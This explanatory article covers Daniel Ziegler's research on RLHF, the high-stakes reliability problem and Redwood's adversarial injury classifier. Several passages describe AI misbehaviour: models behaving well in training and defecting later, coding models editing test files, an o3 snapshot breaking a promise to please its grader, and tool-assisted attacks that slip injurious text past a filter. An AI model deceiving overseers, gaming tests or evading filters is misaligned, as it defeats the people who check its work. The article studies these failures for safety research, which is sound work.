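# Daniel Ziegler on training language models from human preferences, high-reliability filters and oversight of AI labs

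## Daniel Ziegler's career and how he divides the alignment problem

Daniel M. Ziegler is a machine-learning researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. He has worked at OpenAI, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic. He is the first author of a 2019 paper on training a language model from human preferences and of a 2022 paper on a text filter meant to almost never let a harmful sentence through. In June 2024 he signed an open letter on the right of AI company employees to warn the public about risks. He divides the alignment problem into two parts, a division he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. The first is that people have trouble judging what powerful AI systems do, and the second is that a single mistake by such a system could be beyond repair.

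### Career

Before working on machine learning, Ziegler did his first research at MIT on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Such a proof covers every case the program could meet. Catherine Olsson, the other guest, said that verification of neural networks did not yet quite work at scale.

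He began a PhD in machine learning at Stanford and went on leave after two weeks. He said he had little background in the subject and no research plan of his own that he expected to make much difference. After a couple of months of small projects, he spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, reading one or two papers a day from a list of about fifty and rebuilding a handful of the systems they described. He had been at OpenAI for about four months when the 80,000 Hours interview came out in November 2018, so he must have joined around the middle of that year. He was the safety team's first research engineer, and his job was to turn the ideas of researchers such as Christiano and Geoffrey Irving into working prototypes.

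According to METR's staff page *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI building RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and the language model GPT-3, then two years at Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory. Counting from 2018, he moved to Redwood in about 2021 and left in about 2023. He was leading Redwood's adversarial training team in August 2022, when Daniel Filan interviewed him in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Redwood had about a dozen technical staff at the time.

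He went from Redwood to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where he led research on agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. He co-authored METR's 2025 paper on the length of software tasks that AI can complete (ML Anthology, *Ziegler, Daniel M*). METR now lists him as former staff. He wrote in a forum comment, under the name dmz, that he works on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's own safety measures could fail. He was doing that work in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) credited its internal review to him and Evan Hubinger.

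### How people train these systems

A neural network uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers train the network by running it on examples and slightly adjusting the weights so that its outputs score better on a measure they have chosen. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and it can write whole passages by predicting repeatedly. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

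A classifier sorts inputs into categories. To build one, developers usually need labellers, people paid to judge or write examples. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid contractors to label story snippets as injurious, non-injurious or "Unsure", then fine-tuned a language model on those labels to classify new snippets.

Reinforcement learning suits jobs where there is no correct answer to copy. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For most work that people care about, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Ziegler gave Wiblin and Harris the example of a simulated one-legged robot that OpenAI wanted to do a backflip, which is awkward to define in code. People instead watched pairs of attempts and picked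 the better one, and the system learned what they wanted from their choices. A few hundred comparisons worked better than a handwritten reward. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the difficulty lies in judging results rather than writing a formula.

### Judging the work, and surviving one mistake

Ziegler's division of the alignment problem starts with judging results. He told Filan that the division was "basically due to Paul Christiano", who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

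Oversight is hard because training a system requires someone who can tell its good actions from its bad ones, and people may not be able to do that for the work they would most like to hand over. Ziegler thought this difficulty was inherent, since people want very capable AI to do things they cannot do, and they probably cannot evaluate those things either. Filan gave the example of a robot chief executive for Amazon. The company wants to reward decisions that raise its long-run profit, but it doesn't know which decisions those are, so it can neither make them nor grade them. Ziegler replied that people could grade a lot of this work tolerably well if they could see many years into the future and had a process that "wasn't being adversarially optimized against", but they have neither. The second condition matters because training pushes a system towards whatever its graders approve of, so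 if the graders have a blind spot, training will tend to produce actions that exploit it.

Scalable oversight is the search for a way around this problem. In 2018 Ziegler described one candidate, amplification, to Wiblin and Harris. Suppose a person has to judge how good a design for a transit system is. They get ten minutes to think and can hand sub-questions to other people, such as what the system will cost to build and what its economic benefit is. Those people also get ten minutes each and can hand on sub-questions of their own. The resulting tree of people might manage reasoning that none of them could manage alone. In practice, models would take the people's place. They would learn to imitate the individuals in the tree, and also to go straight from a question to the answer the whole tree would have given. Ziegler said this was out of reach for machine learning at the time.

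The other problem Ziegler describes remains even if something like this works and developers can tell good actions from bad ones whenever they check. Each judgment may require running the system many times or consulting many people, which is feasible in training but not for every action in daily use. The system therefore has to get things right when nobody is checking. Ziegler thought that a sufficiently intelligent system with some influence over the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions.

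Ziegler and colleagues imagine labellers who can examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the system produces hundreds of millions in use. Suppose the numbers are 30,000 and 300 million, and the system fails catastrophically once in ten million outputs. If failures occur independently at rate *p*, the chance that *n* checks find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, here about 99.7%. In use, the same system would fail about thirty times. Any failure rate between roughly one in 30,000 and one in 300 million, a range of four orders of magnitude, is likely to show up in use and quite likely to escape the labellers. When Filan asked how low the rate would have to go, Ziegler gave no figure beyond "very, very low". He could accept some rate of recoverable mistakes, but wanted no cases of AI systems irrecoverably taking control from humanity.

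Ziegler, Lawrence Chan and Nate Thomas had written about this division in a May 2022 report for Redwood Research, where they described two easier versions of alignment. In the first, every decision is low-stakes, so no single action can be catastrophic, and the challenge is to oversee the system well enough that people stay in control over time. Mistakes still happen, but developers can collect them and retrain the system before the damage adds up. In the second, single actions can be catastrophic, but oversight is easy, even if it is slow or expensive.

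This division is more precise than the one he described to Wiblin and Harris in 2018, between giving a system the right objective and then optimising for it robustly. "The right objective" doesn't specify how right the objective must be, or in which situations. If stakes are low, an objective only has to be good enough on average in the situations that actually arise, and researchers can work on that problem separately.

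The three Redwood researchers' stated working assumption was that techniques for the two easier versions would combine into a technique for the full problem. They did not argue for this at length, and it isn't obvious. Researchers working on the high-stakes version assume they have a judge who can recognise a catastrophe in any new example. If scalable oversight produces a judge who is good but still makes mistakes, training meant to remove the last rare failures will inherit those mistakes, which may well occur in exactly the cases that matter.

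### The model that behaves until it matters

Filan asked where deception fits. The worry is that a model might pick up a goal its developers did not intend, then behave well in training to avoid being corrected. Ziegler first called this mainly a high-stakes problem, then settled on "a mix of both".

Such a model poses a high-stakes problem because it can earn full marks from a perfect judge and still behave badly later. Ziegler described two ways this might happen. The model could wait for some striking sign that training is over. Redwood Research gives the contrived example of a Bitcoin transaction record long enough to suggest that the year is 2030, which nobody could forge for a test. Or, if the model cannot tell training from use, it could choose to fail at random, rarely enough to go unnoticed in training but often enough to fail eventually in use. The arithmetic above applies to this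 deliberate strategy as well as to accidental failures.

Oversight matters here because a weak judge helps produce the deceptive model. If the model can fool any check its developers can run, training based on those checks can't distinguish it from an honest one.

Filan also raised the possibility that a system might steer the world into a situation it had never met in training and misbehave only there. Ziegler agreed that this was very plausible, but he placed the failure earlier, when the system starts steering, and said that it was up to the oversight procedure to notice and stop it. That seems a reasonable reply, but it turns what looked like a purely high-stakes failure into an oversight problem, because the overseers now have to recognise a bad plan while each step of it still looks harmless.

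Filan observed that if the training signal is right and the system never makes a catastrophic mistake, everything is fine by construction. "I think that's the hope," Ziegler answered, at least as far as alignment goes. Ziegler's two parts do cover the whole alignment problem, but largely because the second is defined by its result, never failing catastrophically, without specifying how to achieve it.

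Ziegler conceded that even with scalable oversight solved, one can have "a system that perfectly plays the training game and then fails". This possibility strongly supports treating high stakes as a separate problem, but it also casts doubt on the remedies. If developers judge a system's reliability by its behaviour under training and testing, a deceptive system will appear highly reliable. They would need tests that the system cannot tell from real use, or a way of examining it that doesn't rely on its behaviour. According to the Redwood report, adversarial training in its basic form might deal with such models "only if we are somewhat lucky about how gradient descent works" (gradient descent being the standard procedure for adjusting the weights). Whether models can tell a test from real use has since become a research question in its own right. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*,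 Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also studied how well the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment.

### Why experiment on present-day models

All of this concerns systems more powerful than any that existed when Ziegler was speaking, but his experiments used small language models. The experiments are relevant to those systems under an assumption that people in the field call prosaic alignment. Ziegler thought it very likely that the powerful systems to worry about would resemble modern deep learning systems, which are many-layered neural networks trained on large numbers of examples, though with important differences.

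He had given Wiblin and Harris his reasons in 2018. Existing techniques were "still really stupid in a lot of ways" but kept solving one problem after another, so it was not crazy to suppose that extensions of them would go a long way. He also thought his team's methods would work with any black box that learns from training data by reducing some measure of error, not just a neural network. A big change in machine learning would make the engineering details obsolete, but most of the approach would still work. This second argument is safer because it does not depend on forecasting which technique wins. The forecast has also been right so far, since the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks that learn from examples.

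But systems that learn in similar ways may still fail in different ways. The small models of 2022 were not scheming, and Ziegler told Filan that most AI failures at the time happened because the systems were "too dumb". So Redwood Research chose projects by analogy. Its staff imagined working in the safety department of a company building transformative AI, asked what earlier research they would wish they had, and looked for a task with the same structure that models of the time could attempt.

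The two papers that Ziegler led fall on different sides of this division. The 2019 paper on human preferences belongs with oversight, since it concerns how to get a training signal when nobody can write one down. It covers only the easy cases, because labellers could read the texts and compare them. The 2022 paper on the injury filter addresses high-stakes failure and avoids the oversight problem by using a kind of mistake that ordinary readers can recognise. Redwood had decided that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind already covered oversight somewhat better than high-stakes failure.

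## Training a language model on human preferences

After the backflip experiment taught a simulated robot from pairwise choices, a team at OpenAI tried the same approach on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million weights on four tasks. For the two style tasks, it continued passages from books with either happy or vividly descriptive text. For the other two, it summarised Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

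### From choices to a reward

First, the untuned language model, ρ, generates four outputs for an input *x*, such as a news article, and a labeller picks the best one. The team had originally asked labellers to score outputs from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Showing four outputs rather than two yields more information for the time a labeller spends reading the article.

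The team then trains a reward model, *r*. It starts as a copy of ρ with a new final layer, so that it gives each output *y* a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*), instead of predicting the next word. Training fits the scores to the labellers' choices, on the assumption that a labeller picks output *b* with probability

P(*b*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y_b*)) / Σᵢ exp(*r*(*x*, *yᵢ*))

Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the first output has a 7.39/12.11 = 61% chance of being chosen. The second has 22% and the others about 8% each. The scores need only a small correction if the labeller picks the first output, but a large one if the labeller picks the last. Training minimises the average of −log P(*b*). The 2019 paper prints this loss without the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would train the reward model to give the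 labellers' choices as low a probability as possible.

The reward model can score outputs that no person has read. The policy, π, is the model that will do the task, and it also starts as a copy of ρ. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Each training run used two million outputs but at most 60,000 human labels, so nearly all the feedback the policy received was the reward model's prediction of what a person would have chosen.

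### The penalty for leaving normal text

A policy trained on *r* alone will produce outputs that score well but are worthless. The team showed this by replacing the labellers with a classifier that rated text as positive or negative. Without restraint, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", regardless of the preceding passage. The classifier rated these outputs 99.97% positive on average.

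The actual reward therefore includes a deduction, the KL penalty:

R(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))

The ratio compares how likely the policy is to write *y* with how likely the original model was. The average of its logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the original model.

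Suppose one output has *r* = 1.5 and a log-ratio of 10, meaning that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce it as ρ is. A second, plainer output has *r* = 1.0 and a log-ratio of 2. At β = 0.1, which the team used for news articles, the first scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 and the second scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. At β = 0.03, the value for Reddit posts, the first scores higher, with 1.2 against 0.94, and the two scores are equal at β = 0.0625.

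The best possible policy under this reward gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), which is the original model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. The penalty keeps the text fluent, varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

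### What the labellers preferred

To compare two models, the team had both write outputs for 1,024 test passages or articles. Three labellers, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, chose between each pair of outputs, and the majority choice won. Models tuned on 5,000 comparisons beat the untuned model 88% to 12% on sentiment and 86% to 14% on descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did barely better. Labellers also preferred the sentiment model trained on human choices to one trained on the automatic classifier, 77% to 23%.

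The summarisation results, with 60,000 labels, were odder.

| Compared with | Tuned model wins, TL;DR | Tuned model wins, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences, copied | 45% | 40% |

A small 2019 model beat human writers 96% of the time, which should arouse suspicion, particularly since it then lost to a rule that uses no model. Ziegler and colleagues found the win over human writers worrisome. They had warned that testing a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it is "perilous", because success shows only that the model fits those people's judgments, which may miss what the researchers care about.

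### Why the summariser copied

The tuned summariser copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, although it had no built-in copying mechanism. It varied where it copied from. It reproduced the first three words of a news article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a tag such as "Winner:". The untuned model also skipped such openings, so the paper does not attribute this behaviour to the reward model.

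The model trained only on human preferences copied heavily from the source, which kept most of its summaries accurate. The authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset for statements that the source did not support, and found 26 accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. The untuned model had 6 accurate summaries on each dataset, and the model trained to imitate human-written summaries had 8 on TL;DR and 19 on CNN/Daily Mail. Adding preference training to the imitation model raised those figures to 11 and 20. This combined model copied far less, but it paraphrased badly, swapping names or joining unrelated sentences. The samples were small and the authors judged accuracy themselves, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 26 to 8.

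One of their two explanations is that copying was the easiest way for the model to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to mark down summaries containing information absent from the source, but none to mark down copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. On this account, the labellers followed their instructions, which were incomplete.

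The team thought this explanation was incomplete, since it doesn't cover why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. In OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, the team said that it disagreed with the labellers and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Its other explanation was that labellers wanted to work quickly, and could do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

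The agreement figures give this second account some support. Guessing among four outputs, two people would agree 25% of the time.

| Chance of choosing the same output | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

On sentiment, labellers agreed with the authors at least as often as with one another, as we would expect if everyone were making noisy attempts at the same task. On TL;DR, they agreed with one another more than with the authors. This suggests that the labellers shared a standard different from the authors', perhaps a preference for copying. But the margins of error, about two points for pairs of labellers and five for the other pairs, are too wide to be sure.

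### A reversed sign

The team's other well-known failure was a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that flipped the sign of the reward and so trained the policy towards the outputs that the reward model rated worst. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while optimising for negative sentiment.

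The researchers had instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out when training had finished. They later suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let a labeller halt the run.

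The KL penalty worked as intended throughout. It keeps the model's text fluent, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning to write fluent but bad text when the reward favors bad outputs.

### When to collect the labels

A policy that has changed a lot writes text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Labellers can therefore judge the current policy's outputs throughout training, while the team retrains the reward model on the growing set of judgements, as it did 19 times in these experiments. The team called this online collection. In offline collection, labellers judge only the original model's outputs, and the reward model then stays fixed.

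The choice made no difference for the style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on CNN/Daily Mail. It is unclear how much of this advantage is real, because results varied a good deal between training runs and the team could not afford to repeat them with human labellers. On TL;DR, for instance, labellers preferred the model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%.

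Online collection was also very difficult to run. OpenAI needed labels back in about half an hour, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, that person's choices might already have shaped the reward model. A bug in any part of the system broke all of it. The team blamed its results mainly on data quality and proposed working in batches. They would collect labels, train the reward model, hold it fixed while training the policy, then collect new labels on the improved policy's outputs. This allows as much time as quality control needs, and the reward model is still trained on recent outputs.

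### The second attempt at summaries

In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, with Ziegler among the lead authors, published *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They switched to collecting human judgments in batches and had people compare pairs of summaries instead of sets of four. They also used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, and started the policy from a model already trained to imitate human-written Reddit summaries.

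Much of the effort went into training and managing the labellers. According to the appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), new recruits received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

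Those percentages are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because two people guessing between two summaries agree half the time. A fairer measure sets chance agreement at 0% and perfect agreement at 100%. On that scale, agreement among researchers was 48% on TL;DR in 2019 and 46% in 2020, so judging summaries had probably not become much easier. Agreement between labellers and researchers rose from 17% to 54%.

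The results also held up better. Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-weight model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Part of this advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. That model also copied slightly less than its imitation-trained counterpart, with 46% of its word pairs matching the post in order, against 49%.

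The answer to the earlier question about copying seems to differ between the datasets. On news, the better-trained labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. When the researchers reviewed 20 cases where that preference was strong, they mostly agreed with the labellers. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point and ten contained information missing from the article, probably because they were website "highlights" meant for readers who had already seen the headline. The preference on news can therefore be explained without careless labelling. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly, whereas in 2019 the first three sentences had beaten the human-written summaries 97% to 3%. Better labelling is the most likely reason, but the 2020 team had also filtered the posts and kept only human-written summaries of a certain length. The unfiltered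 2019 data included very poor summaries, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

So much changed at once that nobody can say how much each change contributed. The team also had no comparison model trained on an equally expensive set of human-written examples. It did establish a limit to the method. It trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the results. Summaries improved at first and then got worse while the predicted score kept rising, until the reward model's ratings were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The reward model had learned from a finite number of comparisons on a narrow range of summaries, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce summaries outside that range.

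*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an independent reproduction of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built from scratch, and lists more than twenty implementation details that mattered. The reproduced models improved with size, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-weight model. GPT-3.5 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones, so the win rates are weaker evidence of what people prefer.

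### InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to nearly anything a customer might type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) said in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they followed the procedure of the 2019 and 2020 papers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt to train a reward model, and the team used PPO with a KL penalty to train the fine-tuned model to score well on it. The labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

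Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so its outputs did not just suit the people who trained it. But the labellers were guessing at what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted. They also disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, and the model still learned from one side's choice.

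### Pleasing the grader in 2026

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. Developers also train models, particularly on programming, with automatic graders that run tests on the result, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Automatic tests avoid the errors that human raters make when they are tired or rushed, but they can fail to measure what their designers wanted, and a model can learn to pass them anyway. Redwood Research trained two models this way on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

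In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training makes models attend to the grader itself. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever is scoring it and acts on its beliefs about that scorer. The 2019 summariser didn't need this stronger property to copy sentences, since a model can learn to copy because copying was rewarded, without representing the labellers at all.

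Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to please its users act alike whenever the same behavior satisfies both. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader rewards one harmless coding style while users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies use the style that their documents say the grader rewards, the model is trying to please the grader. The researchers tested the method on three models they had each trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but did worse on the model trained to please users. Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Ziegler, had earlier used invented documents in a related way in their 2025 audit of a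 model trained to exploit reward-model errors.

They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the results for pairs without a grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The results were starkest in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%.

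This is good evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because it comes from one training run on short tasks, and the increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same behavior in other models, including METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

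A model may also pick up habits that no grader rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. During training, a trait that tends to accompany good actions becomes more common, even though it doesn't affect the reward, and a trait that tends to accompany poor actions becomes rarer. If none of the available actions shows the trait, training cannot increase it. The 2019 summariser could have come to copy more in this way if labellers were rewarding accuracy and the untuned model was rarely accurate except when it copied.

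The cause matters to developers because the remedies differ. Better instructions and closer contact with labellers seem to have fixed most of the copying. They would help less with a model that has learned to infer what its grader rewards, since it can score perfectly under a better grader too. Højmark and colleagues expect that further training may then teach the model only what that particular grader rewards, without settling how it behaves when it infers that nobody is grading.

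## Building a text filter that should almost never fail

Ziegler's 2022 project at Redwood Research addressed the high-stakes half of the alignment problem. The system had to continue a story by one sentence in which nobody was injured, with injuries representing catastrophes. Ziegler told Filan that the original hope was for "many nines of reliability", as in 99.999%.

The system had two parts, a generator and a classifier. The generator, a language model with 2.7 billion weights fine-tuned on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and produced a fourth. The classifier, which had 304 million weights, scored that sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the generator produced another sentence, up to 100 times, until one passed. This procedure is called rejection sampling.

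### What counted as an injury

Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to count any new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and any sign that an injury already mentioned was worse than a reader would have expected. Illness and death counted too. Labellers were to go by the most natural reading of the text.

Some cases were still debatable. In one test snippet, a character tells a returning friend, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." The labellers called the snippet injurious, though the friend may have just been drunk rather than hurt or ill.

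Only 2.4% of the generator's ordinary continuations contained an injury, so the team searched for text more likely to contain one, such as stories with the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. The resulting training set had 166,210 labelled snippets, of which 10% were injurious. In training, the team treated "Unsure" labels as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

### Three rounds of attack

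The team then looked for injurious snippets that the classifier would accept, and retrained it on what they found. Contractors first wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit a snippet when its score fell below 0.05. Next, the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful snippets, changing names and details but keeping the events, and kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.

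For the last round, contractors used a tool to help them rewrite injurious snippets. They had to lower the score while keeping the injury. The tool highlighted the words that affected the score most, and clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

People had to confirm every attack, because swapping words until the score drops may remove the injury. A program could check for this only if it recognised injuries better than the classifier did, and Ziegler pointed out to Filan that the team should then have used that program as its classifier. The checking was necessary, since labellers found injuries in only 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases used for training, 46% of the handwritten snippets and 62% of the tool-assisted ones. The team also tried training a language model to write attacks, but it often produced harmless snippets that a classifier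 had wrongly rejected, and its output lacked variety.

### Choosing the threshold

A filter that rejects everything never lets an injury through, so the team needed to measure how much filtering reduced the quality of the text. It asked contractors to compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The team then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this score stayed above 48%.

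The resulting thresholds were around 0.002, so the classifier rejected anything it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This was far stricter than the 0.05 used when collecting attacks. Such strict thresholds were practical largely because a story can go in many directions, so if the classifier rejects one good sentence, the generator can usually find another. Ziegler expected them to be less practical for a task with few good answers.

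### What adversarial training changed

To see what each round contributed, the team trained four classifiers on the same number of snippets, replacing some ordinary ones with attacks each time. It tested them on 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of them injurious.

| Training data | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
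| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Plus GPT-3 paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary failures, but it made deliberate attacks take longer to find. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find an adversarial example against the first classifier and 26 minutes against the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Most attacks designed for the earlier classifiers failed against the last one, while attacks designed for the last one worked nearly as well on its predecessors. Its remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

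A doubling is a real improvement, but a contractor could still break the filter in under half an hour. One reader of Redwood's May 2022 announcement had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, and thought the first doubling was probably the easiest. The team agreed that it had hoped for more, but noted that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model of this size.

Another reader objected to Redwood's claim that the tool made finding failures "1000x cheaper". Redwood had estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would mean labelling about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The reader argued that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. Redwood accepted this and ran the head-to-head test that produced the 20- and 44-minute figures. In that test, the tool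 made attacks 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. An earlier, informal trial with a single contractor had suggested it made them ten times as fast.

### Measuring a very rare failure

The difference between two misses and three is too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses are also consistent with a wide range of failure rates. If the true rate were about 6 in 100,000, a sample of 100,033 would still contain two or fewer failures 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 6 in 100,000, or about three times the observed rate.

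Even a sample with no failures may be too small to show that a filter is reliable enough. If the failure rate is *q*, the sample needs about 3/*q* examples before the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a team therefore needs about three million examples without a failure. At Redwood's labelling prices, that would cost around $1 million.

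These bounds apply to random snippets, but a reader of the filtered stories sees only what the classifier accepts. Suppose that a share *p* of the generator's continuations of some prompt are injurious, and that the classifier accepts a fraction *m* of the injurious ones and *a* of the harmless ones. Each attempt then has a probability *pm* of producing an accepted injury and (1 − *p*)*a* of producing an accepted harmless sentence. Since the system keeps trying until the classifier accepts something, the probability that it ends with an injury is

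*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If *m* is 0.0008, or about two misses in 2,447, and *a* is 0.75, the system fails about 0.003% of the time at the average injury rate, *p* = 0.024. During a sword fight, where *p* might be 0.95, it fails about 2% of the time, because it needs about 26 attempts to get a sentence accepted and the classifier could make a mistake on each one. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and *m* itself may vary from prompt to prompt.

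Violent prompts also tend to drop out of a sample of accepted snippets, because the classifier rejects most of their continuations. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by generating 100 continuations of each prompt and recording the fraction accepted. They gave the prompt a weight *w* equal to one divided by that fraction, so a prompt with 5% of its continuations accepted counts twenty times. The estimated failure rate is

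Σ *wc* / Σ *w*

where *c* is 1 for an injurious snippet and 0 for a harmless one, and the sums run over accepted snippets. (The paper prints them as running over the whole test set, which would count injuries that the classifier had caught.) Ziegler told Filan that labelling the filtered outputs of all four classifiers would have taken four times as many labels. He also admitted that the team had already collected its data when it realised that the simpler calculation was wrong.

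The estimates were 0.003% for the first classifier and 0.002% for the last, with intervals that reached down to zero. The team warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger, since the sample could easily have missed a few failures with high weights. The weights should add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so one more failure in the sample with the maximum weight of 100 would have raised the last classifier's estimate from 0.002% to about 0.1%.

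### The reassessment

In September 2022 Ziegler published Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a much less favourable account of the project. The team now thought the tone of its May announcement was too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved.

Once the paper was finished, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to build a failure far more blatant than the contractors' typical ones. After a peaceful scene in a garden, the continuation began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and trailed off into a list of patrol equipment. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

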